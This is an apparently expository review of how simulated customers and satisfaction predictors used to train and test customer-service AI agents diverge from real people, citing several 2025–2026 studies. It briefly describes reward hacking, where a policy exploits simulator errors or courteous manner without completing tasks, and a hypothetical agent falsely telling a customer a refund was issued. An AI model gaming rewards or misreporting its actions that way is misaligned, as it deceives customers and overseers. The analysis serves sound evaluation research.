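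In an example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, customers buy one product 80% of the time when the agent recommends it and another product 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its customers bought something. A new agent that always recommends the better product would make a sale to 80% of real customers. The simulated customers still buy only 50% of the time, because labels from the old agent's record determine who buys. This error hides the improvement, so an agent in training would get no extra reward for making the better recommendation. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest conditioning the simulated user only on traits that are fixed before the chat, such as low patience, or updating its state turn by turn from what has happened so far. Whether a customer with low patience becomes frustrated can then depend on how good the agent is.

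### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even errors that favor no agent in particular cause trouble when a developer selects the agent with the highest score. Suppose that the true quality of many candidate policies follows a normal distribution. The simulator adds an error to each score, which also follows a normal distribution, varies as much as the quality does and is independent of it. A policy that scores 10 points above the average is then, on average, only 5 points better with real customers. A high score can come from high quality or from a lucky error, and since both vary equally, each accounts for half of the lead. In general:

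expected real lead = apparent lead × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the errors have three times the variance of the quality, only 2.5 of the 10 points remain. This could happen late in training, when the candidates are similar in quality and their scores differ mainly because of the simulator's errors.

A theorem by Lee and colleagues shows how the gap between the chosen policy's apparent and real quality depends on the number of candidates. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 5 points and a developer picks the best of eight policies, the winner will on average appear 10 points better than the mean but really be 5 points better. With 100 policies, the figures are about 18 and 9. A simulator with errors of this size still ranks three out of four pairs of policies correctly, so ranking accuracy can look reasonable even when half of the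 apparent gain is not real.

Under these assumptions, selection still improves real quality, but only by half as much as it raises the simulated score. Real quality can fall while the simulated score rises only if the errors violate these assumptions. For example, the errors may be much larger for some behaviors than for others, as with the repeated offer. Training can find those behaviors because it produces new replies instead of only choosing from a fixed list.

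Errors can also systematically favor the worse option. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 30%. Each outcome comes with ten irrelevant yes-or-no details, which are "yes" 10% of the time for the better option and 90% for the worse one. If a model must use a single rate per option for both the success and the ten details, its best fit is 16% for the better option and 85% for the worse. Selecting the option with the higher predicted success rate therefore always selects the worse one. In a customer-service transcript, the details might be pleasantries, and the success might be a single line showing that the refund went through. Real language models aren't limited to one rate, so the example proves only that a model can fit whole conversations as well as its design allows and still get the outcome wrong.

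### Simulators for training and simulators for testing

These results give some support to Bernard and Balog's view that training and testing call for different simulators. A simulated user that behaves exactly like real customers would give every agent its true score, provided the reward is correct. An unrealistic one can also score an agent correctly if its errors cancel out, but still be unsuitable for training that agent. For example, suppose real customers accept offers of store credit and offers of an exchange 50% of the time each, while simulated customers accept them 70% and 30% of the time. An agent that makes each offer equally often gets the correct score of 50%. If it then trains with the simulated customers, it will learn to offer only store credit, and its simulated score will rise to 70% while its real score stays at 50%.

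Bernard and Balog's evidence is weaker than this argument. They took conversations from five domains, including restaurant search and online shopping, and checked how well simulators built on four of them matched users in the fifth. In six of ten comparisons, simulators that resembled users more closely tended to predict the agent's success rate less accurately. In one case, a simulator was closer to real behavior than another on both measures of similarity, but its predicted success rate was off by 80 percentage points, compared with 20 for the other.

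Four of the five datasets didn't record whether the user succeeded, so Bernard and Balog calculated success with a formula that assumed a level of patience and an attitude for each group of users. These traits affected success but not the simulators' action probabilities, so the design produced some of the disagreement. Bernard and Balog also trained no agents, and they call for further experiments.

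In search, *AutoSim* found the two aims closer together. Its simulator's relevance judgments were already similar to those of human assessors, but the evaluation remained biased until the simulated users also behaved more like real ones. Training, though, may need more than resemblance to real users, since the more forthcoming simulated user produced the better agent in the RLVER experiments.

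## Real people in the simulated user's place

Calculating any of these bounds requires measuring how much simulated customers differ from real ones. In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a comparison in which either a person or one of 31 language models played the customer. τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, its database check and the agent, GPT-5.2, stayed the same.

The 451 participants, all living in the United States, came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read the instruction that a simulated user would receive, for instance to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, chatted with the agent until the task seemed finished, and then completed a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which produced 495 conversations and made it possible to compare people with each other.

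A judge model then discarded conversations in which the participant had played the part carelessly or invented facts. In a check on 51 conversations, it also rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. The remaining participants may therefore have been more careful than typical customers.

### How the simulated customers behaved

When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns contained a polite word such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 15.3% of people's turns. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0%.

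This changes the agent's job. In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", ran into an authentication error, tried a user ID and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method together, thanked the agent and finished in three turns.

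GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate. It proposed another way forward, such as trying a different email address, in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. People were more likely than GPT-4o to complain that something was ridiculous. UserLM-8B, a fine-tuned simulator, expressed uncertainty too rarely, in only 3.0% of turns. It also sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

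As the agent, GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. GPT-5.2 did worse with all four fine-tuned simulators than with people, but they attribute this to the simulators' poor instruction-following, since an agent can't return the right item if the customer asks for the wrong one. A lower success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

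### The User-Sim Index

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, which is the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them concern behavior: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these averages several measures, such as the share of polite turns. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is:

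score = 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o's politeness therefore earns 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3 × 100, or about 48 points, and its short turns earn about 7.

For the fifth score, which concerns outcomes, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded across all the simulators. At each level they took the absolute difference between the agent's success rate with people and its success rate with the simulator being scored. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, and the score is 100 × (1 − calibration error). The sixth score measures in the same way how close the simulator's survey answers are to people's.

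The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. People compared with other groups of people reached 92.7.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
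| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Scores tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's models.

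Simulators do best in the outcome column. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indexes of all 31 because its writing was so unlike a person's, yet its calibration error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people. The gap in overall success can't be larger than the calibration error, so an agent's score with this simulator was within about 8 points of its score with people. Some of those 8 points are probably chance, because each group of people had only one conversation per task. This result is better evidence than Bernard and Balog's own data for their suggestion that a simulator can predict performance without resembling users.

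The index has weaknesses as a guide for training. Rare behaviors weigh heavily in the formula. A simulator that never asks for clarification gets 0 on that measure, even though people ask for it in only about 1% of turns. The measures match words, and the one for reactions counts "instead" or "frustrated" even when the agent has not just made a mistake. They also compare averages over all conversations, whereas the simulation lemma depends on how the customer answers in a given situation. None of them counts how often a customer accepts an offer that the instructions rule out, such as store credit for the broken grinder.

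The ranking seems to hold for more than one agent. Zhou and colleagues retested five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the order stayed largely the same. But they had no human conversations with that agent, so the new scores still compare the simulators with people who were talking to GPT-5.2.

### Telling the simulator to act more like a person

An obvious remedy is to describe these differences in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 of the tasks, prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

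| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns proposing another way forward | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
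| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it expressed too much uncertainty, and it showed less emotion even though the prompt asked for frustration. The index fell partly because its formula is sensitive to rare behaviors. A drop in emotional turns from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers the score on that measure by 30 points. The rise in calibration error is harder to dismiss, because the agent's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a small first experiment that doesn't rule out better prompts.

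### Ratings, and the verdict of the database

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task and rated it on efficiency, smoothness, whether they would use it again and other measures. Zhou and colleagues had language models answer the same questions, and looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose closeness to people was about average. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much more highly than people did, overrating how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale and the overall score by 18%. However, it judged task completion slightly more strictly than people did.

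The interface may explain some of the first gap. It showed participants intermediate steps, such as the agent's searches, and some participants said this made replies look long-winded. An ordinary customer chat would hide those steps, which might make the agent seem more human.

A constant bias of this kind would do little harm in GRPO, which only compares rollouts with one another. But a model that rates almost every agent as pleasant is still a problem. If its ratings barely differ between good and poor conversations, those small differences may have little to do with what people would have noticed.

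The database check's results did not match people's judgments either. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. They judged it successful in 67% of those that passed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in the other 33%. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were also nearly the same in both groups.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check captures almost nothing of the quality people perceive. That doesn't make people's verdicts the better reward, because the two can disagree for several reasons. The check may be wrong, since audits found faulty answer keys in many of these tasks. It may also be right to pass an agent that refuses what the customer wanted. The check gave a pass in 81% of the cases where participants said the agent had clearly explained a policy obstacle.

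The customer may also be wrong. If the agent tells her that $80 is on its way to her card but has issued store credit instead, she has no reason to report a failure when the chat ends, though the database would show it. A customer's rating and a database check would each miss failures that the other catches, so an agent trained on only one could improve its score without improving on the other.

### Dialects, countries and ages

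Two months earlier, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had asked whether simulated users stand in equally well for different groups of people. They used only the retail half of τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of 18 tasks. Most groups had about 40 people. The US groups were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English in three age bands, while participants in the other countries were aged 18 to 34.

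The choice of simulator alone changed the agent's success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 67.0% of conversations when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking in between. A developer who switched to a newer simulator halfway through a project could mistake a higher success rate for an improvement in the agent.

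For the comparison with people, GPT-4o played the simulated customer. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with speakers of African American English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so the simulated customer was a worse substitute for speakers of African American English. (Zhou and colleagues adapted their measure of error from Seshadri and colleagues, whose version is nearly the same but has six levels of difficulty.) The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the smaller of these two groups had only 22 people.

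The table covers ages 18 to 34, the only band that all the groups share.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the dialect gap within the United States was significant even after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

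The cause of the dialect gap is less clear. The two American groups differed in race as well as dialect, and their messages were similar on the simple measures that Seshadri and colleagues report. Both groups wrote between 12 and 13 words per turn and were polite in about 19% of turns. But the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, when helping speakers of African American English (39.0% of conversations, against 25.2% for the other American group). With the simulated customer, the rate was 32.2%, which falls between the two groups, so an agent trained against this simulator would practice at a level of difficulty that matches neither.

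Prompting also made the simulated user match some groups better and others worse. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted the simulated user to use politeness sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a local name and city moved it 7.9 points closer to Indian participants but 8.6 points further from Kenyan participants.

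### Inflated on average, too low on hard tasks

Seshadri and colleagues also report an error that seems to conflict with the "easy mode". The agent's success rate in simulation was too low on the hardest tasks, though it was too high on middling ones. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

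The averages in the two studies are compatible. On the 18 tasks Seshadri and colleagues used, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans, so simulation inflated its score by about 5 points. The 50.0% follows from the design, because they picked three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.096, so it can't have inflated the overall score by more than about 10 points. The 14-point gap between 63.6% and 77.8% came from the most favorable of 31 simulators.

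The error in an agent's average score also depends on the mix of tasks. If a simulator scores an agent 20 points too low on hard tasks and 10 points too high on all the others, the average will be 5 points too low when half the tasks are hard, but 4 points too high when only a fifth are. Seshadri and colleagues gave hard and easy tasks equal weight, but the full retail set contains more easy tasks, and the same pair of models succeeded on it 67.8% of the time. An average over all of τ-bench, as Zhou and colleagues report it, will therefore mostly reflect the tasks on which simulation is too optimistic.

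Some of the pessimism about hard tasks also comes from how Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty. They ran each task five times with the simulated customer and used those same runs as the simulator's score. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs and being scored as 0%. If all success rates were equally common to begin with, tasks that failed five times would succeed about 14% of the time on further runs with the same simulator, which could account for nearly half of the 30.8%. By the same calculation, tasks with three successes in five would succeed about 57% of the time. That is still far above the 39.0% with people, so the optimism about middling tasks is the more reliable finding.

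For training, that is probably also the more harmful error. Under GRPO, an agent learns nothing from tasks it never completes in simulation, even if it would do much better with people, but it does learn from tasks it completes about 60% of the time. Not all tasks with mixed results were misleading, though, since in the comparison across countries the simulated customer tended to match people best on tasks with success rates of 20% or 40%.

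### Tutoring, writing and exam questions

Outside customer service, some simulators have predicted people's judgments fairly well. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people got help from one of nine AI assistants with a math problem or a piece of writing, then rated that help from 1 to 10. GPT-4o played the same users with the same assistants, and a second copy of GPT-4o did the rating.

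With a basic prompt, the simulated math students wrote about 90 words per message, while real ones wrote 16. Ratings from the simulated conversations still had a rank correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. (A rank correlation of 1 means that both rank the assistants in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.) Dou and colleagues then gave the simulator a profile of each user, including message length, how they gave feedback and what they wanted from the document, which raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for one with a person.

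This is the best result for simulators among the comparisons with people, and it shows that they can help a developer choose between assistants. It is less promising for training, because the profiles came from the real users' own conversations and so described how each person behaved in the same chat the simulator was trying to reproduce. A developer could reuse such profiles to test a new assistant, as Dou and colleagues did, but would first need the conversations with people.

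The correlations also compare averages over about 17 conversations each, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for each conversation. Ratings of single conversations often differ between people. When two people worked on the same writing topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases. A correct ranking of assistants can also depend on very small differences in score. In a later test of 18 assistants on writing, the best simulator gave 17 of them average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. The other, Phi-3 Medium, is an older and weaker model and averaged 5.57.

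*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had a firmer standard of success because its tasks were multiple-choice questions with known answers. People answered questions on math, physics and morality with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A simulated user, also GPT-4o, then attempted the same task. It failed to reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how often people would answer correctly. Across questions, its accuracy correlated with people's at about 0.4 for both assistants.

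The mistakes mostly began with what people typed. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly when given the full text, but that people working with it still got wrong. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations. Usually the person had asked a related but different question, often leaving out a number or condition that the problem needed. Customers create the same kind of difficulty when they leave out an order number, but an agent doesn't face it with a simulator that supplies every detail.

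Fine-tuning the simulated user on some of these conversations raised the correlation on new questions to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the assistant and 0.65 with Llama. This is a clear gain and a better result than the fine-tuned simulators had on τ-bench, perhaps because this one was trained on people doing the same task it was tested on. But giving Llama the full question, with no simulated user, already predicted people's results with a correlation of 0.61, which was better than using the simulated user before fine-tuning.

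### Simulated customers who are always pleased

In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025; a third Wang-led group, based mainly at Tsinghua University) compared 2,124 conversations that 146 people had with an assistant to 1,856 in which the user was simulated. The tasks were to plan a trip, a meal, a gift or a way to learn a skill. Simulated users were polite in 99.8% of their conversations, compared with 4.7% for people. They gave positive feedback in 99.6%, compared with 25% for people, who mostly gave no feedback. They promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6% for people.

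If nearly every simulated customer thanks the agent, a satisfaction predictor based on the transcript can't use those thanks to tell conversations that helped from ones that didn't.

Asking the simulated users directly worked no better. They rated the assistant's answers for detail, practicality and variety on a scale from 0 to 2, and their averages were above 1.9 on all three. Human annotators who read the same conversations gave lower ratings. The gap was largest for the variety of the meal plans, which the annotators rated 0.65 and the simulated users rated 1.59.

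Real and simulated users both usually began with an overall plan and then refined parts of it, though simulated users often skipped the refinement when choosing gifts. A judge model rated the assistants' suggestions highly useful in about 99% of conversations with either kind of user. These comparisons are less controlled than those on τ-bench, because people talked to assistants from several companies, while simulated users talked only to OpenAI's models. The assistants' replies to people were also more than twice as long. These differences don't affect the gap between the simulated users' ratings and the annotators', since both rated the same conversations.

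### People who only played customers

Researchers recruited all these people, mostly for pay, and assigned most of them a role. No participant on τ-bench lost money or missed a flight if the agent made a mistake. Chang and colleagues paid 10 cents for each correct answer to make people care about the result, and Dou and colleagues let participants choose a problem or topic that interested them. Both steps help, but neither gives participants the motives of a customer who wants a refund.

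This could distort the human results in either direction. Participants had to learn what they wanted from a page of instructions, and they sometimes got it wrong. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real customers can be unclear or give the wrong order number, but they seldom misunderstand what they want. If many of the failures came from participants misreading their instructions, agents would do better with real customers than with these participants, and simulated users would overstate agents' success by less than the results suggest.

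On the other hand, a participant has little reason to argue when the agent refuses a refund, or to get angry on the third attempt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from having a genuine need. Their participants could stop once the instructions seemed complete. The woman with the broken grinder would learn only from her card statement whether the agent had done what it said, but everyone in these studies gave their ratings before a statement could have arrived.

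## Predicting satisfaction from logged conversations

Unlike these studies, a company's own archive has ratings from customers who were pursuing their own goals. A satisfaction predictor learns from such records, so what its score means depends on who labeled the conversations and what they were judging.

"Satisfaction" often refers to any of four different labels. In the grinder case, the first is the customer's own rating, which might be two stars out of five, if she gives one. The second is the rating an annotator guesses from the transcript, which might be four because she wrote "ok, fine." The third is whether the case was resolved, and it wasn't, because the $80 is not on her card. The fourth is her later behavior, such as calling her bank or ordering from another shop. A predictor that is accurate about one of these labels can be wrong about the other three.

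### PARADISE

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T proposed *PARADISE*, a method for turning users' ratings into a formula that can score new conversations. The formula combines task success with the costs of the conversation:

performance = α × N(κ) − sum of w_i × N(c_i)

Task success, κ, measures how well the information exchanged matches what the task required, with a correction for matches that would occur by chance. Each c_i is a cost, such as the number of utterances. N puts all the measures on one scale by subtracting each measure's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The developer collects conversations that users have rated, then uses linear regression to find the weights α and w_i that best reproduce the ratings.

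Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data from 16 callers to two train-timetable agents. The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances, which clear up misunderstandings, a weight of 0.78. Agent A has the higher average task success (0.83 against 0.66), but it averages 27 repair utterances per call, compared with about 10 for agent B. Agent B therefore scores higher. Because the weights come from ratings, an agent that fails more callers can score higher if its calls are less tiresome.

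Once a developer has the weights, the formula needs no further ratings, so it can serve as a reward. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used it to train ELVIS, an agent that read people their email over the phone. (The work itself dates from around 2000.) In 219 calls from 73 people, ELVIS chose at random between ways of leading the conversation, summarizing a folder and reading messages. The regression then gave:

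performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

Completion is the caller's report of whether they finished the task. Recognition measures how well the system understood the caller, and rejections are the share of turns in which the system said it had not understood. The formula explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and about as much in calls not used to fit it.

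Using this reward, ELVIS learned to ask for one piece of information at a time and to start reading the first matching message at once. Six new callers then gave it an average satisfaction score of 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 during training. The test was small and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Part of the gain came from dropping the caller-led style, since system-led training calls already averaged 28.9. Still, real people supplied both the training calls and the final ratings, which is not true of most later work. Walker also points out that task completion alone would not have distinguished between the strategies, because callers could finish the tasks with any of them.

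The positive weight on rejections is an adjustment that applies once the other three measures are known, and it doesn't mean that callers enjoy being misunderstood. But a policy with more freedom could raise this reward by rejecting more of what callers said, as long as the other measures didn't get worse. ELVIS could only choose from a short list of strategies, and its share of rejections stayed at 5%.

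Walker and colleagues warned against applying a formula from one agent or task to another. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a test of this in which a formula predicted satisfaction much better for one new system than for another. The formula also couldn't distinguish between groups of users.

### Annotators instead of customers

Few public datasets contain customers' own ratings, so researchers have often paid other people to guess them. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) hired 40 annotators to rate satisfaction from 1 to 5 at each user turn in 6,800 conversations. At least three of them rated each conversation, and their ratings agreed moderately well. Almost half of the conversations came from a real Chinese online shop.

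The annotators rated each turn before reading the customer's next message, and their instructions defined satisfaction by what the system had achieved. A 2 meant the system understood the request but did not satisfy it at all, and a 5 meant it satisfied the request completely and efficiently. These labels are therefore closer to an outsider's judgment of whether the request was resolved than to a customer's feelings. A correct refusal would get a 2 even from an annotator who thought the customer would accept the refusal.

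Dissatisfied turns were rare and hard to predict. Sun and colleagues selected conversations that showed signs of negative emotion, yet the annotators gave the middle rating to 83% of the turns from the online shop and marked only 9% as dissatisfied. The best model identified dissatisfied turns with an F1 score of 0.185. F1 combines the share of flagged turns that are truly dissatisfied with the share of dissatisfied turns that the model flags. A rule that flagged every turn would score about 0.17 (calculated from the published label counts). On two of the other four datasets, the best model scored below such a rule.

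The models did not transfer well either. With five possible ratings, guessing gives an average recall of 0.20. Models scored between 0.21 and 0.29 on the kind of conversation they were trained on, and between 0.20 and 0.25 on other kinds. Two years later, *Schema-Guided User Satisfaction Modeling for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2023) still listed the inability to handle unseen tasks as a weakness of all existing methods.

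A smaller study by Sun and colleagues suggests why dissatisfaction is hard to detect. When the shop's system misunderstood a request, 64.3% of customers explained further, 17.1% switched to a human and 9.7% left. Most customers therefore wrote messages similar to those of a satisfied customer with another question.

### Language models as readers

Developers no longer need to train a satisfaction predictor for each domain, because they can describe the rating scale to a language model in a prompt. The most detailed recent test on real customers comes from Dimension Labs, a vendor with an interest in a good result. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) had GPT-4.1 score 8,880 support conversations at a large consumer-goods company without showing it the customers' ratings. The model's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the ratings customers gave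 at the end of a chat.

A correlation of that size doesn't show that a model can identify unhappy customers. Sun and colleagues' best rank correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.89, depending on the set of conversations, but their models were poor at finding dissatisfied turns. With GPT-4.1, the model's score and the customer's differed by at least two points in 83 of the fewer than 400 chats that had both. Hong and Potteiger emphasize that the correlation rises to 0.914 without the divergent cases, but removing the largest errors raises any correlation, and they acknowledge that the higher figure doesn't validate the method.

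Their reading of the 83 transcripts is more useful. In 39 of them the predicted score was too high, and in 23 of those the assistant was fluent and courteous but didn't complete the task. For example, when a customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack, the assistant kept offering general guidance. GPT-4.1 predicted a 4, but the customer gave a 1. If these scores were used as the reward, a policy could gain more by improving its manner than by completing the task. Only about 6% of the scored chats had this fault, but training could make it much more common.

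In the other 44 cases the predicted score was too low. Most often the problem was still unsolved, but the customer was happy with how the assistant had handled it. One customer reported that a large bag was missing from an order. The assistant couldn't fix this but recorded the details. The model predicted a 2, which fit the unsolved problem, but the customer gave a 5.

Satisfaction is harder to predict for single messages. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. The task was to tell from the person's next message whether the previous reply had been marked, which was true for 17.8% of messages. Performance was measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly, averaged over stricter and looser ways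 of flagging. Random flagging scores 17.8%, while GPT-5.1 reached about 26% and the best method about 33%.

The best method used BERT-small, a tiny model by current standards, trained on part of the same data. It may have benefited because messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data. More context didn't help GPT-5.1. Its score fell to about 20% when it was also given the assistant's reply, apparently because it misclassified ordinary changes of topic as complaints. The customer's previous message was more informative for methods that look for unusual messages. For example, one customer asked for an Instagram profile text and then typed only "SHORTER". The second message reveals little on its own, but the abrupt change in style suggests that the customer was dissatisfied.

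Other recent work tries to give predictors more information. *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026) labels the customer's emotion in each turn, so that a model can track how it changes. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the old problem of differences between user groups. It sorts users into two clusters and trains a model for each, so that the majority's tastes don't determine everyone's predicted rating.

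*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) combines the satisfaction predictor and the simulated user in one model. Before each user message, the model writes a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5, which the researchers use as a reward. It learned from about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, to which Gemini 3.1 Pro added the thoughts and ratings. On new conversations, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.39 to 0.45 with Gemini's, depending on model size. This correlation measures how well the model copies Gemini's guesses, which are annotator labels even though they are written in the first person. Naous and colleagues also report that their models agree with real users' ratings better than prompted models of the same size do.

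Gemini itself, when prompted to play the user, scored only 0.49 against its own labels, probably because it had the user's next message when labeling but not when predicting. Even that message often gives little evidence of satisfaction, since Gemini classified 84.6% of users' reactions as neutral, 14.2% as criticism and 1.3% as praise.

### How well one target predicts another

Some customers in Hong and Potteiger's study answered a longer survey, so the model's scores can be compared with several of each customer's own judgments.

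| GPT-4.1's score for | Customer's own answer | Rank correlation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | Rating in the chat | 0.65 | 385 |
| Overall satisfaction | Overall rating in the longer survey | 0.54 | 81 |
| Outcome | Whether the problem was solved | 0.45 | 86 |
| Product | Willingness to recommend | 0.06 | 72 |

The correlation is lower for questions that are less directly about the conversation. For resolution, the score matched the customer's answer exactly in 37% of cases and was within one point in 80%. With so few answers, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.26 and 0.60. The resolution answers also reflect only whether customers believed, when answering, that the problem was solved. On τ-bench, many people believed that the agent had succeeded when the database check showed that it had failed.

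The last row compares willingness to recommend with the model's predicted score for the product, not its overall score, and people recommend products for many reasons besides a support chat. The row therefore doesn't prove that satisfaction is unrelated to loyalty. The product score was just as unrelated to customers' intention to buy again (−0.06). Hong and Potteiger had no data on what customers did later, such as whether they contacted the company again about the same problem.

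GPT-4.1 also barely distinguished between the targets. Its overall and outcome scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, and the sum of the separate scores predicted the customer's rating no better than the overall score alone. Some correlation is expected, since a solved problem usually pleases the customer. But a developer who replaced a satisfaction score with a resolution score from the same model and transcript might get nearly the same reward.

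### The customers who don't answer

Only 6% of the conversations in that study had a customer rating. The customers who gave ratings may differ from the rest, so the ratings may not be representative even if they are all honest.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 customer conversations and resolves the problem in 600 of them. If 20% of those 600 customers answer the survey and 5% of the other 400 do, the shop gets 120 answers from customers whose problems were resolved and 20 from the rest. The resolution rate among respondents is then 86% (120 of 140), while the true rate is 60%.

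A predictor trained on those 140 answers reproduces their error. In this example, customers with resolved problems are four times as likely to answer, so the odds of resolution among those who answer are four times the true odds. Even a predictor that fits the answers perfectly would predict a 63% chance of resolution for a type of conversation whose true chance is 30%. It would predict 86% where the true chance is 60%, and 97% where it is 90%.

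The predictor still ranks conversations in the correct order, which helps somewhat with training methods that compare rollouts. But it overestimates the chance of resolution everywhere, most of all in conversations where that chance is low. This distorts the gaps between scores and can give the worse agent a higher average. Suppose one agent has a 60% chance of resolving each conversation. Another has a 95% chance in half of its conversations and a 35% chance in the other half, so it resolves 65% overall. The predictor would give the first agent an average of 0.86 and the second 0.83, and training would favor the agent that resolves fewer problems.

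Two studies of real support conversations suggest that customers who don't answer satisfaction surveys are less satisfied than those who do. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) analyzed about 167,000 chats with Samsung's support staff. Only 16.2% of customers answered the survey, and 20.3% of those who did were dissatisfied. A neural network trained on their chats predicted that 54.5% of the customers who hadn't answered were dissatisfied.

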